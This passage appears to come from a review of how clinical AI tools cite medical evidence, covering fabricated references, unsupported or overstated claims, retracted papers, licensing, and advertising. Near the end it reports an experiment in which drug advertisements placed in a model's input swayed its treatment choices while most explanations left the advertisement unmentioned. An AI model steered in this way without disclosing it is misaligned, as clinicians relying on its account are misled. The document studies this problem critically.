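Retrieval explains a large part of the range. OpenEvidence had no fabricated citations in 2024, and Lotan and colleagues later confirmed none. Ettien and colleagues suspect that OpenEvidence takes its references from the search features of medical collections instead of generating them. Perplexity, which is built around web search, came next in their comparison. Among general-purpose models, Grok 4 had a fabrication rate of 50% in neurocritical care with search off, while Sidhu and colleagues found no fabrications in about 180 of its references on surgery. Search may explain this difference, but patients' questions about hernias and appendicitis are also easier to source, and the surgical study does not report whether search was on.

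A model may also have search available without using it. In March 2026, GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% of its references in neurocritical care with search off, and with search available, the surgeons could not verify 33% of its references on open fractures. They counted books and guidelines as unverifiable, which inflates their figure, but having search available evidently gave little protection against fabrication. ChatGPT can start a search automatically, and neither orthopaedic team recorded when it did.

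*GhostCite* (2026), the larger test, found that between 14% and 95% of citations were invalid across 13 models, and that online search had no consistent effect. A possible reason, given in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), is that a model connected to a database can still corrupt the details of a reference while processing the search results. If so, software that copies the database record into the answer unchanged gives much more protection than a model that searches and then retypes the reference.

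The fabrication rate also varies with the model version. Given the same surgical questions on the same day, Grok 3 fabricated 34% of its references and Grok 4 fabricated none, although Grok 3 supplied only about 29 references. Whether a subscription is paid is a less reliable guide to the rate. The free version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated no references in short cardiology lists, while the paid version fabricated 7% in orthopaedics. A free service can do worse when it runs an older or smaller model, as several services in the 2024 and Italian tests did.

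Longer lists carried more risk in the cardiology study, where all ten fabrications came after the eleventh reference. For the broad, emerging topic, Di Febo and colleagues requested 22 studies, and nine of the last eleven did not exist. They chose that number because a published systematic review included 22 such studies, so enough real papers existed. Their suggestion that fabrication begins when a request exceeds the available evidence therefore does not fit this case. ChatGPT-5 apparently failed to find the real papers and filled the list with invented ones. The longer requests also added restrictions on study type and date, which may have contributed.

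Other studies give mixed evidence on whether longer lists contain more fabricated references. *GhostCite* found no consistent effect of the number of references requested. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked whether the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had copies of the dead web addresses that AI systems cited. Between 3% and 13% of all the cited addresses were dead and had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. A Google research agent that gave 113 links per question had the highest rate, but an OpenAI agent that gave 41 had a rate of only 3.5%. A long list is therefore a reason for caution and does not show that the research was thorough.

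Fabricated references also appear to be more common on new and narrow topics. In neurocritical care, 7% of references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage were fabricated, compared with 50% on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once. Of the two questions, only the one on blood pressure has large trials. Seifi and Seyfi treat this pattern as exploratory because they had only 30 references per topic, but it agrees with earlier findings. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* cites Mugaanyi and colleagues' analysis of four models, in which fabrication exceeded 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. Clinicians are less likely to need help with a famous trial than with an obscure question, so tests on well-studied topics probably understate how often they will be given fabricated references.

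Failure rates vary partly because the studies define failure differently. In the ChatGPT-5 orthopaedic study, the rate is 7% if only fabrications count and 51% if any bibliographic error counts. Bernstein and colleagues also classed papers missing from PubMed as fabrications, so they may have counted some real papers as fabricated. The librarians who compared chat tools with PubMed counted partly wrong references as real, and the cardiology researchers corrected small errors without reporting them as failures.

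Whether a wrong identifier should count depends on how the reader uses it. An emergency physician looking for evidence on blood thinners for dialysis patients can ignore a wrong page number, but a wrong PMID opens a different paper, so the physician must search by title and decide whether the intended paper exists. That takes perhaps a minute, which is much of the time many clinicians will spend on a search.

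A rate per reference also leaves out answers that have no references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no references for 14 of the 20 rosacea questions, and only one of its six reference lists contained a fabrication. Giving no references is better than inventing them, but it leaves the clinician without provenance for most of the answers.

### Errors cluster in particular answers

The orthopaedic study shows how errors are spread between answers. The 2,736 references came from 350 queries, an average of 7.8 per list, and 49.34% of them were fully correct. If every reference had the same independent chance of being correct, the chance that a whole list was correct would be about

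0.4934^7.8 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

That is one or two lists out of 350, but Bernstein and colleagues found 28 (8%), about twenty times as many. So the errors cluster, with almost none in some lists and far more than average in others.

The 0.4% is approximate because lists ranged from 3 to 18 references, and short lists are more likely to be fully correct by chance. Differences in list length cannot explain the gap, however. At least three quarters of the lists had six or more references. Even if all of those had exactly six and the rest had three, independent errors would leave only about 4% of lists fully correct. Fabrications also cluster. At least one list contained seven, and at the overall rate of 7.13%, the chance of that in a list of 18, the longest in the study, would be about 1 in 7,000.

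Several things could explain this pattern. ChatGPT may have searched the web for some questions and answered others from memory. The topic matters, since none of the lists on hip dysplasia in children was fully correct. The grading may also contribute, because each student checked only the references from their own queries, so one lenient student could make a run of lists look perfect.

Two other studies show the same unevenness. De Caro and colleagues asked ChatGPT for ten articles on human papillomavirus vaccination in three separate sessions. The first two lists contained a total of 12 exact matches to real articles. The third contained one, and its other nine references received the maximum error score. In the other study, Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull, but nine out of ten on each of two other topics in neurocritical care.

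A clinician who spot-checks a reference and finds an error has good reason to distrust the rest of the list, because errors tend to occur together. Finding a correct reference is only weak evidence that the others are correct. If a clinician picks one reference at random from a list in the orthopaedic study and it is correct, the chance that the whole list is correct rises from 8% to about 16% (0.08 divided by 0.49), so roughly five out of six such lists still contain an error. Most of those errors are wrong details in references to real papers, which matter less than fabrications. The practical course is to check the references behind the statement that will affect the patient, even if others on the list are correct.

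Because nonexistent references tend to cluster in the same answers, a hospital testing a tool before adopting it should check one reference from each of thirty answers rather than ten from each of three. Three answers could all happen to have good lists, or bad ones, so sampling more answers gives a better estimate of the overall rate of nonexistent references for the same amount of work. The test should include narrow questions as well as common ones.

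### What a quick check can catch

The usual quick check is to click the link or identifier. This catches many fabrications, since 54% of the fabricated citations in the neurocritical study had no identifier and another 42% had a wrong one. A missing identifier is only weak evidence of fabrication, because 14% of the fully accurate references also lacked one. Three of the 85 fabricated citations had a working identifier, so a clinician who checked only that the link opened would have accepted them. Comparing the title on the page with the title in the reference is safer, although a mismatch may come from a bibliographic error in a reference to a real paper.

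Software can do some of this work before the clinician sees the answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and let them correct broken links before finishing. The share of broken links fell below 1% for all three, from 16.0% for GPT-5.1, 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Medicine could benefit more than most fields, because in their main test 17.4% of Claude's links on health questions failed to open, its worst result across 32 fields.

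However, the check helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, ran the same check but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, partly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. Academic publishers often block such visits, so many links to journal articles are among the hardest to test automatically.

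## Do the cited papers support what the tool says?

A link can work even when the paper doesn't support the sentence beside it. Lotan and colleagues did not determine whether the papers OpenEvidence cites support its statements. To find out, someone has to read each paper and compare it with the tool's wording.

A real paper can fail to support a statement in at least five ways. The examples below again use the case of the man on dialysis who needs a blood thinner.

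| Problem | Example | Where the mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|
| The paper says something else | The reference leads to a paper on kidney stones | Title |
| The paper concerns other patients | The trial excluded people on dialysis | Eligibility criteria, sometimes only in the full text |
| The answer overstates the finding | An observational study found fewer strokes among people taking the drug, and the answer says that the drug prevents strokes | Study design and stated limitations |
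| The answer reports only part of the finding | The drug reduced strokes but increased serious bleeding, and the answer mentions only strokes | Full results |
| The reference follows the wrong sentence | The paper supports the advice on dose but stands beside a claim about bleeding | The sentences and references around it |

A clinician who opens the link will notice at once that the paper on kidney stones is off topic. The other papers all look relevant, and skimming them may even make the clinician more confident in a wrong answer.

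### Real papers on unrelated subjects

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested general-purpose models on 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases. When prompted for citations, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 PubMed IDs. Of these, 34 (5.9%) did not exist, so a test that checked only for existence would have given Opus a score of 94%. But 455 (78.9%) belonged to unrelated papers, and 88 (15.3%) to clinically relevant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse.

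PubMed numbers its tens of millions of records roughly in sequence, so a number a model invents will usually match some real paper. Some of the mismatches may be bibliographic errors in references to the right paper. The researchers were also comparing the models with their own system, on diseases that few papers cover, so these rates are probably worse than a clinician would see on common questions.

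Specialised clinical tools that copy references from database records largely avoid this error, but they can still retrieve a paper that does not fit the question.

### The Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence

Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published such a case in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. They asked OpenEvidence specific questions about medicines and examined both its answers and its summaries of the sources. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. It also reports that, when asked about managing miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply to the question.

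The miscarriage answer is the more useful of the two for understanding provenance. OpenEvidence reportedly requires every response to have a source, but that rule cannot catch a cited study that does not apply to the patient. A pharmacist can check a suspicious dose against the drug's official label in about a minute, whereas a reader can only tell that a study does not apply by knowing what it examined and what the patient needs.

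WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from an association of Wisconsin health librarians, points out that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how these tools summarise their sources. The study partly fills that gap by showing that the errors occur, but it does not estimate how often. The team ran specific queries and did not sample the questions clinicians ask, so a percentage calculated from those queries would mean little.

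If drug questions made up their usual share of OpenEvidence's queries in June 2026, clinicians asked roughly 3.9 million of them that month. An error in one answer per thousand would mean about 3,900 wrong answers. The Wisconsin study doesn't establish whether the true error rate is far lower or far higher than that. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools "in tandem with other resources", which is sensible at any plausible error rate.

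### How researchers measure support

To estimate a rate, researchers need a method they can apply to hundreds of answers. Most use some version of this one:

1. Split each answer into statements, each containing one medical fact that a reader could check.
2. Pair each statement with the source that the tool cites for it.
3. Have a judge, either a person or a language model, read both and decide whether the source supports the statement.
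4. Calculate the share of statements with support, and the share of answers in which every statement has support.

The splitting matters because one sentence can contain several claims. For example, "Drug A prevents strokes in dialysis patients and causes less bleeding than drug B" contains one claim about strokes and another about bleeding, and a trial may support only one of them.

The share of statements that sources support can be much higher than the share of answers that are fully supported. If sources support 90% of statements, and each answer contains five statements that are supported or unsupported independently of one another, only about 59% of answers are fully supported (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). A vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% even though about two in five answers contain at least one unsupported statement.

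Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, made the first large medical study of this kind, using a system called SourceCheckup. The prompts appear in an earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). A language model wrote questions from medical texts, and the models under test answered in two or three sentences, with a web address for every fact. Another prompt then divided the answers into distinct medical facts, leaving out remarks about an answer's own limitations. GPT-4 judged the sources and agreed with doctors 88% of the time, according to *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*

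At least half of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. The tested systems, which included GPT-4 with Bing search, are now old, so the figures are out of date, but the method is still useful.

A statement can also be true without being supported by the source cited for it. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer literature, counts a correct statement as unfaithful if the source does not contain it. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* that evaluations often compare AI output with human judgments without checking whether the underlying documents support it. A high accuracy score therefore does not show that the cited papers support the output.

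### What recent models achieve

The most detailed recent measurement comes from Johns Hopkins University, in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 14 models the same 222 questions, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They told each model to follow every clinical claim with a word-for-word quote from the section it used.

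Software checked that the quotes appeared in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether the quotes supported the claim. Its input was only the question, the claim and the quotes, about the same information a busy clinician has after reading the quote without opening the guideline.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims whose quotes support every detail | Claims supported after a second search of the guideline |
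|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most models quoted accurately, and the small ones that did not often left out citations or put them at the end of the answer. The larger problem is that a genuine quote may not support the details a clinician would act on, such as timing and dose. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended counselling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quote supported the drug, dose and purpose, but gave no starting week. Similarly, GLM-5.2 gave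 dose ranges for two statins beside a quote that named the drugs but no doses.

Opus had usually read the evidence but quoted too little of it. Its quotes fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, but 97.7% had at least partial support. When the researchers had the judge search the guideline sections again for missing details, the supported share rose to 85.1%. The remaining 15% were not necessarily invented, because the search covered only claims with extra details and skipped others, such as those without a quote. Quoting too little is much less dangerous than inventing a recommendation, but the clinician still has to find the missing sentence.

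Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims came with at least one genuine quote. The quotes contradicted only two of these claims and gave no support to 118. Most of the other claims that fell short were partly supported, and about 87% of the shortfall was detail missing from the quote. In 293 claims the model made the recommendation stronger than it was in the source, and in 115 it extended the recommendation to a wider group of patients. Together these make up 5.8% of the claims with quotes, and they are the main concern because searching the guideline again would not find support for them.

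Even the better models give many answers in which some claims lack sufficient quotes. GPT-5.4 made an average of 2.4 claims per answer, so if its failures were independent, about half of its answers would have sufficient quotes for every claim (0.756^2.4 ≈ 0.51). The share would be higher if failures cluster, as fabricated references do.

Claude models wrote longer sentences, which are harder to support in full, but they also scored below GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when told explicitly that the quotes must cover every point, though a gap remained.

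The automated judge seems reliable enough for these comparisons. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement with the judge was 0.86 and 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement with each other was 0.85.

The test was also easier than clinical use. Zhang and colleagues generated the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained an answer, which is not true for many questions that clinicians ask. They tested general-purpose models inside their own system and did not measure failure rates for OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI.

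### Overstatement

A summary can be faithful in every number and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three changes between the original text and the summary:

- A finding about a stated number or group of people becomes a claim about a whole category, as when "most patients in the trial improved" becomes "the treatment helps patients".
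- A result in the past tense becomes a general fact in the present tense.
- A description of what happened becomes a recommendation about what to do.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one. Asking it to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so the tendency is not inevitable in language models.

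The study also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles. The criteria are strict, and many doctors would see nothing wrong with "the drug reduces mortality" after a good trial. But this comparison is the study's best evidence because Peters and Chin-Yee applied the same criteria to the experts' summaries.

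All ten models are out of date. The 5.8% rate of strengthened or widened claims in the Johns Hopkins test suggests that newer models overstate less. However, that test used guidelines, which already contain recommendations, and required a quote for every claim. Neither study shows how often a clinician would prescribe differently because of the wording.

Overstatement also appeared when models searched for the evidence themselves. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2025 test in which two models with web search drafted updates to a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. Specialists had already begun their own revision, which remained confidential until October, so the researchers could compare the models' drafts with a text that neither model could have seen.

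GPT o4-mini-high made 62 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 36. Both models often described modest effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini tended to present early-phase results as standard treatment. In the drafts, a newer drug combination replaced the established chemotherapy, whereas the specialists kept both as options. The drafts also presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care in Germany, which a reference to a real American approval does not support.

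Knauer and colleagues attribute some of this overstatement to the sources the models cited. News reports, which are rarely cautious about trials, made up 23% of Gemini's references and 19% of GPT's.

The totals of 62 and 36 include both serious and trivial errors. In many of GPT's errors, it swapped a paper's first and last authors, which would not affect a patient. But GPT also gave the wrong study data 15 times and invented 12 studies.

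### When an answer combines several papers

The same GPT model had been 99.2% accurate on a simpler task, in which it was given the names of 80 landmark cancer studies, one at a time, and extracted details such as the number of participants and the main results. In its guideline draft, only 16 of 26 reported results (61.5%) matched the source in both number and clinical context. Gemini got 20 of 23 right.

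GPT's accuracy also fell as the draft went on, from 11 of 13 results in the first half to 5 of 13 in the second. The researchers call this "attention dilution" but say other technical limits could explain it. With only 13 results in each half, the size of the fall is very uncertain. The comparison with the 80 studies is also not quite fair, because landmark trials are easy to find and that test was in English, while the drafting was in German. The comparison still suggests that a model can report one paper correctly but make mistakes when it must combine many.

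A tool can attach the results of one real trial to the name of another. Knauer and colleagues classed such "chimera" errors as wrong data. They are hard to spot because the trial and the number are both real and concern the right disease. A reader will find the error only by looking for the number in the cited paper.

An answer can also mislead when the papers behind it disagree. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* cites work by Javadi and colleagues in which the accuracy of retrieval-augmented generation dropped by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted each other. The systems merged the conflicting findings into one answer without mentioning the conflict, so a user might find a supporting paper for each sentence and still not know that experts disagree.

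The best available figures on partial reporting come from a comparison with Cochrane reviews, a widely respected series of systematic reviews. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, put 268 questions from recent reviews to OpenEvidence. Its answers covered 51.7% of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions, and 50.8% of the answers contradicted the review on at least one fact. OpenEvidence did better than Google's AI Overview and AI Mode, which contradicted the review in 56.3% and 59% of their answers.

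These figures do not directly measure unsupported citations, because an answer can differ from Cochrane while accurately reporting its own sources. The count of contradictions is also uncertain, because two doctors agreed on only 69% of statements when they independently judged whether a review supported each one, contradicted it or did neither.

In the same study, Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of AI agents working on such questions. They found failures of synthesis in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6, so better search would not have prevented most of the failures. Some agents presented "very uncertain" evidence as firm, and others gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the documents they had retrieved.

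In *DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), eleven biomedical specialists rated answers to 100 research questions without knowing which system had written them. They linked the poorer answers from OpenEvidence, OpenAI Deep Research and Google AI Mode to missing citations, weak evidence and imprecise language. The best of these three systems earned a top rating for the relevance of its references on 59 questions, compared with 81 for the researchers' own system. The specialists had contributed the questions, and only 24% were clinical, so the ranking is weak evidence about everyday use.

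### Faithful to a bad source

A tool can also report its source correctly and still mislead if the source is wrong. Reuter, Philippone and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Generative AI in clinical practice* with NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user uploads and links its statements to the relevant passages. They were replying to an article that praised NotebookLM as a quick way for eye doctors to digest the literature.

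Given an uploaded document claiming that eating rocks is healthy, NotebookLM advised the user to tell patients so and cited the document. It also stated that 2 + 2 = 5, based on a similarly false source. Both answers would pass a test of whether the citation supports the claim. Google intends NotebookLM to stay close to the user's material, so in a sense it worked as designed. Clinicians are unlikely to upload a paper on eating rocks, but they could more easily mistake a discredited study for a reliable one.

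Two other examples show NotebookLM failing with sound material. When given 20 documents on children's voice disorders, it counted 16. When asked which documents disagreed, it did not list them and repeatedly cited the first one. Reuter and colleagues tested the product in early 2025 and present a handful of examples but no failure rate.

Errors in respectable sources spread in the same way. A model drafting the lymphoma guideline cited a published paper accurately, but the trial registration number it copied from the paper was invalid.

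## Who decides which sources the tool can use?

A clinician can open every paper an answer cites and still not know which papers the tool left out. In the dialysis case, an answer might cite two sound trials of a blood thinner and omit a third that found more bleeding. The tool maker's licences and ranking rules determine whether the third trial could appear at all.

### What the licences cover

OpenEvidence's collection is the best documented. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, says the company has trained its tool only on material it may legally use. According to *OpenEvidence*, a 2026 review of the tool, the company trained it first on freely available US government sources, such as the Food and Drug Administration, and later on licensed journals.

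OpenEvidence's first large journal deal was with the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and four sister titles. It covers everything they have published since 1990, according to the company's announcement (OpenEvidence, 2025). The JAMA Network then licensed the full text of its 13 journals, EMARKETER reported. In March 2026 the publisher Wiley added more than 400 journals and books, including the Cochrane reviews, according to R&D World. Paragi also lists the treatment flowcharts of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, and guidelines from nine other organisations.

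Elsevier, which publishes *The Lancet*, is not on Paragi's list. It makes ClinicalKey AI, so it has a commercial reason not to supply a competitor.

Paragi puts OpenEvidence's whole collection at more than 35 million publications. That is about the size of PubMed, which has no full texts, so OpenEvidence probably holds only the abstract of most papers that are neither licensed nor free to read. When a paper is in a licensed journal, a doctor without a subscription may be able to open only the abstract, even though the tool used the full text.

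Some of the evidence comes from outside journals. Paragi reports that when the published literature has no answer, OpenEvidence queries Alexandria, a repository of more than 10 million observational studies that Atropos Health generated from patient records and insurance claims. In Atropos's own analysis of about 3,000 complex questions from physicians, PubMed-based retrieval answered roughly 44% and Alexandria gave usable answers to another 50%. If those figures are even approximately right, Alexandria matters a great deal for hard questions. Clinicians should notice when an answer relies on it, because observational studies are weaker evidence of a treatment's effect than randomised trials.

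A large collection also has to stay current. Paragi advises clinicians to check the date of each cited paper and whether an answer about cancer uses the latest version of the NCCN guideline.

### Licensed journals, one publisher's text, or the open web

UpToDate Expert AI uses only UpToDate's own text. Readers can look up who chose the studies, but the tool cannot go beyond what UpToDate covers.

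A general-purpose model with web search has no fixed medical collection. It can use pages that its search service finds and the publisher's website lets it open. Its training may also favour certain papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, between 77% and 92% of the real papers that ten models cited were free to read, although only about half of published research is. The models also favoured famous work. For the two GPT-5 models, the median cited paper had more than 1,000 citations. Both tendencies would make it harder for a specialist to find a small recent trial in a subscription journal.

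| | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI | General-purpose model with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who determines the sources | The company and the publishers that license to it | UpToDate's authors and editors | The search service and the websites that admit it |
| Likely gaps | Full text from publishers without a licence | Topics and studies the authors have not covered | Subscription journals, recent or little-cited papers |
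| Main funding | Advertisers and investors | Subscriptions, often through hospitals | Subscriptions and investors, with advertising planned for ChatGPT |

### Country and language

Most of the guideline bodies on Paragi's list are American, and the large journals publish in English. A national guideline available only in Spanish or Chinese probably appears in such a collection as an English abstract, if at all.

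*Promise or Precaution* (2026) offers some evidence that the sources a tool can use affect its answers. Eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Uruguay and Taiwan, searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and told it where they worked. They rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate. They rated searches from the United States higher for agreement with management guidelines and for overall value. This difference needs confirmation because there were only 80 ratings, and the clinicians were rating answers for their own study and knew which country each search named.

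Access also varies by country. OpenEvidence withdrew its service from the European Union and the United Kingdom on 27 April 2026, citing uncertainty about AI regulation (Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*).

### Ranking rules that nobody outside can inspect

Even if a tool could search every paper, it would still have to rank them. In August 2023 OpenEvidence announced a feature called "Why Was This Source Cited?". This feature and the evidence grades that the company added in 2026 apply only to papers that the tool cited.

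Nobes and colleagues ask whether a ranking that puts guidelines, systematic reviews and large trials first will undervalue studies of ordinary patient care. They write for Open Pharma, which promotes the communication of research sponsored by drug companies, so they have an interest in such studies being seen. The question is still fair, because large trials often exclude patients like the man on dialysis, and observational studies may be the only evidence available.

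Lotan and colleagues found that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent and came from high-impact journals, and that the concentration in particular journals varied by specialty. A ranking based purely on quality would often cite *NEJM* and *JAMA* because they publish many of the most important trials, but so would a ranking that favoured licensed partners. Comparing how often OpenEvidence cited Wiley's journals before and after March 2026 would help to distinguish between these explanations, if the researchers used the same questions each time.

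Access alone does not explain which papers a general-purpose tool handles well. *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (2026) tested five AI platforms on randomly chosen articles from four leading journals (*BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *NEJM*). The average score for retrieving correct bibliographic details was only 0.29 (higher is more accurate). Scores varied by journal and platform, but not by publication year.

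### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when errors or misconduct mean readers should no longer rely on it. The paper normally stays online with a notice attached, but copies made earlier don't have one.

Language models can be trained on those copies. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) compared lists of retracted papers with peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers. The researchers estimate that peS2o contains about 8,831 (48%) of the 18,553 retracted health and biology papers they searched for. They also checked 145 retracted papers from all fields and found that, for 115 of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

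Retrieval can also bring in retracted work. A tool may hold a copy from before the retraction, or cite a newer article that relies on the retracted one. The same researchers took a random sample of 400 retracted papers and found that 212 were cited by works published at least a year after the retraction. Some of those works may have cited the paper to criticise it.

Models cannot be relied on to identify retracted papers without looking them up. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models offline on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classed them as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. A tool maker could catch nearly all retracted papers by checking each reference against OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, before displaying it. OpenAlex listed 397 of the 400 randomly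 drawn retracted papers and marked 392 of them as retracted.

The tools that Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) evidently did not do this reliably. Between June and September 2025, the researchers tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* and a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

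ChatGPT-5 did best, giving five correct answers each for 8 of the 15 papers. Three research tools (Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS) did not do this for any paper. When the researchers asked only about the topic, Microsoft Copilot presented the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8.

Labenbacher and colleagues analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health care. In their preprint, they report five correct answers for 2 of 13 papers. OpenEvidence did well on the topic questions and badly on questions about a named paper's status. The topic questions are closer to what clinicians ask, so the poor overall score probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary use. But a good score on the topic questions does not prove that the tool filters out retracted papers, because it may have left out the paper for some other reason.

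The scoring was also strict, as an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. Retraction does not always overturn a finding. In 2018, NEJM retracted one of the 15 papers, a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, and replaced it with a corrected analysis that reached similar conclusions.

These are all 2025 versions, and current ones may do better. Opening the source can reveal a retraction that the tool doesn't flag. In *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center describe searching Consensus for a retracted article and getting it back with no warning, but the link led to the publisher's page, which displayed the retraction prominently.

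### Who pays, and whether it changes the answers

OpenEvidence is free to US clinicians because advertisers and investors pay for it. The physician and critic Miljković (2026) writes in *OpenEvidence is a technological Trojan horse at the gates of clinical practice* that it has raised close to $700 million. By October 2026 it was valued at $15 billion, Stenlund (2026) reported in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*. *OpenEvidence monetizes physician attention*, an investment research note from Sacra, puts the price of its drug advertising at $70 to $150 per thousand views. Drug companies pay that much because the doctor may be choosing a treatment when the advertisement appears.

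OpenEvidence says that advertisers cannot influence its answers, that its answer and advertising systems are fully unconnected, and that it clearly marks advertisements. Its advertising policy, dated August 2024, allows "contextual" advertisements, which normally means advertisements matched to what the reader is looking at. Such matching is compatible with the promise that advertisers cannot influence answers if information about the question passes to the advertising system and nothing passes back. The company can change the policy at any time at its sole discretion. No outside audit confirms the separation, so clinicians have to rely on the company's word.

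Some critics object to advertising even if it is kept completely separate from the tool's answers, because an advertisement can influence the doctor directly. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* describes drug advertisements that appear while a doctor waits for an AI answer. It cites the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which recommends that journals not sell advertisements for placement beside editorial content on the same product. EBSCO publishes DynaMed, a competitor to these tools, so it gains if doctors follow its advice to avoid tools with drug advertising. But the editors' recommendation predates this rivalry and applies to the same situation.

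Managed Healthcare Executive reports that officials in the US health department's inspector general's office have warned that a doctor at the bedside cannot tell objective decision support from a tool that industry has biased, and that such bias could lead to criminal prosecution. They were writing about tools inside electronic health records and did not accuse OpenEvidence.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment from Mount Sinai in New York that tested how drug advertisements affect models' treatment choices. The team gave 12 general-purpose models 33 clinical cases, with or without a labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

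The size of the effect depended on the model's maker. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) reports a rise of more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, but no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models. The advertisements shifted the choice among acceptable drugs but did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable ones, so a doctor checking an affected answer against a guideline would find nothing wrong with it. Only 29.9% of the written explanations mentioned the advertisement.

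This experiment did not include OpenEvidence, and the researchers put the advertisement directly into the model's input, which OpenEvidence says it does not do. The result is a good reason to insist on keeping advertisements out of the model's input, but it is not evidence that OpenEvidence has put them there.

A model can also favour a company's product without any advertisement. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports that five leading models tended to recommend well-known brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, these choices substantially raised spending on medicines. The likely cause is that those brands are more visible online, which rules about labelling advertisements would not change.

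So far nobody has shown that advertisers or investors change the answers of a specialised clinical tool. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) found only two relevant studies of consumer health chatbots, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. The Mount Sinai team recommends testing systems with and without promotional material. OpenEvidence could commission an independent test of this kind and publish the results.

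### Journals as suppliers and judges

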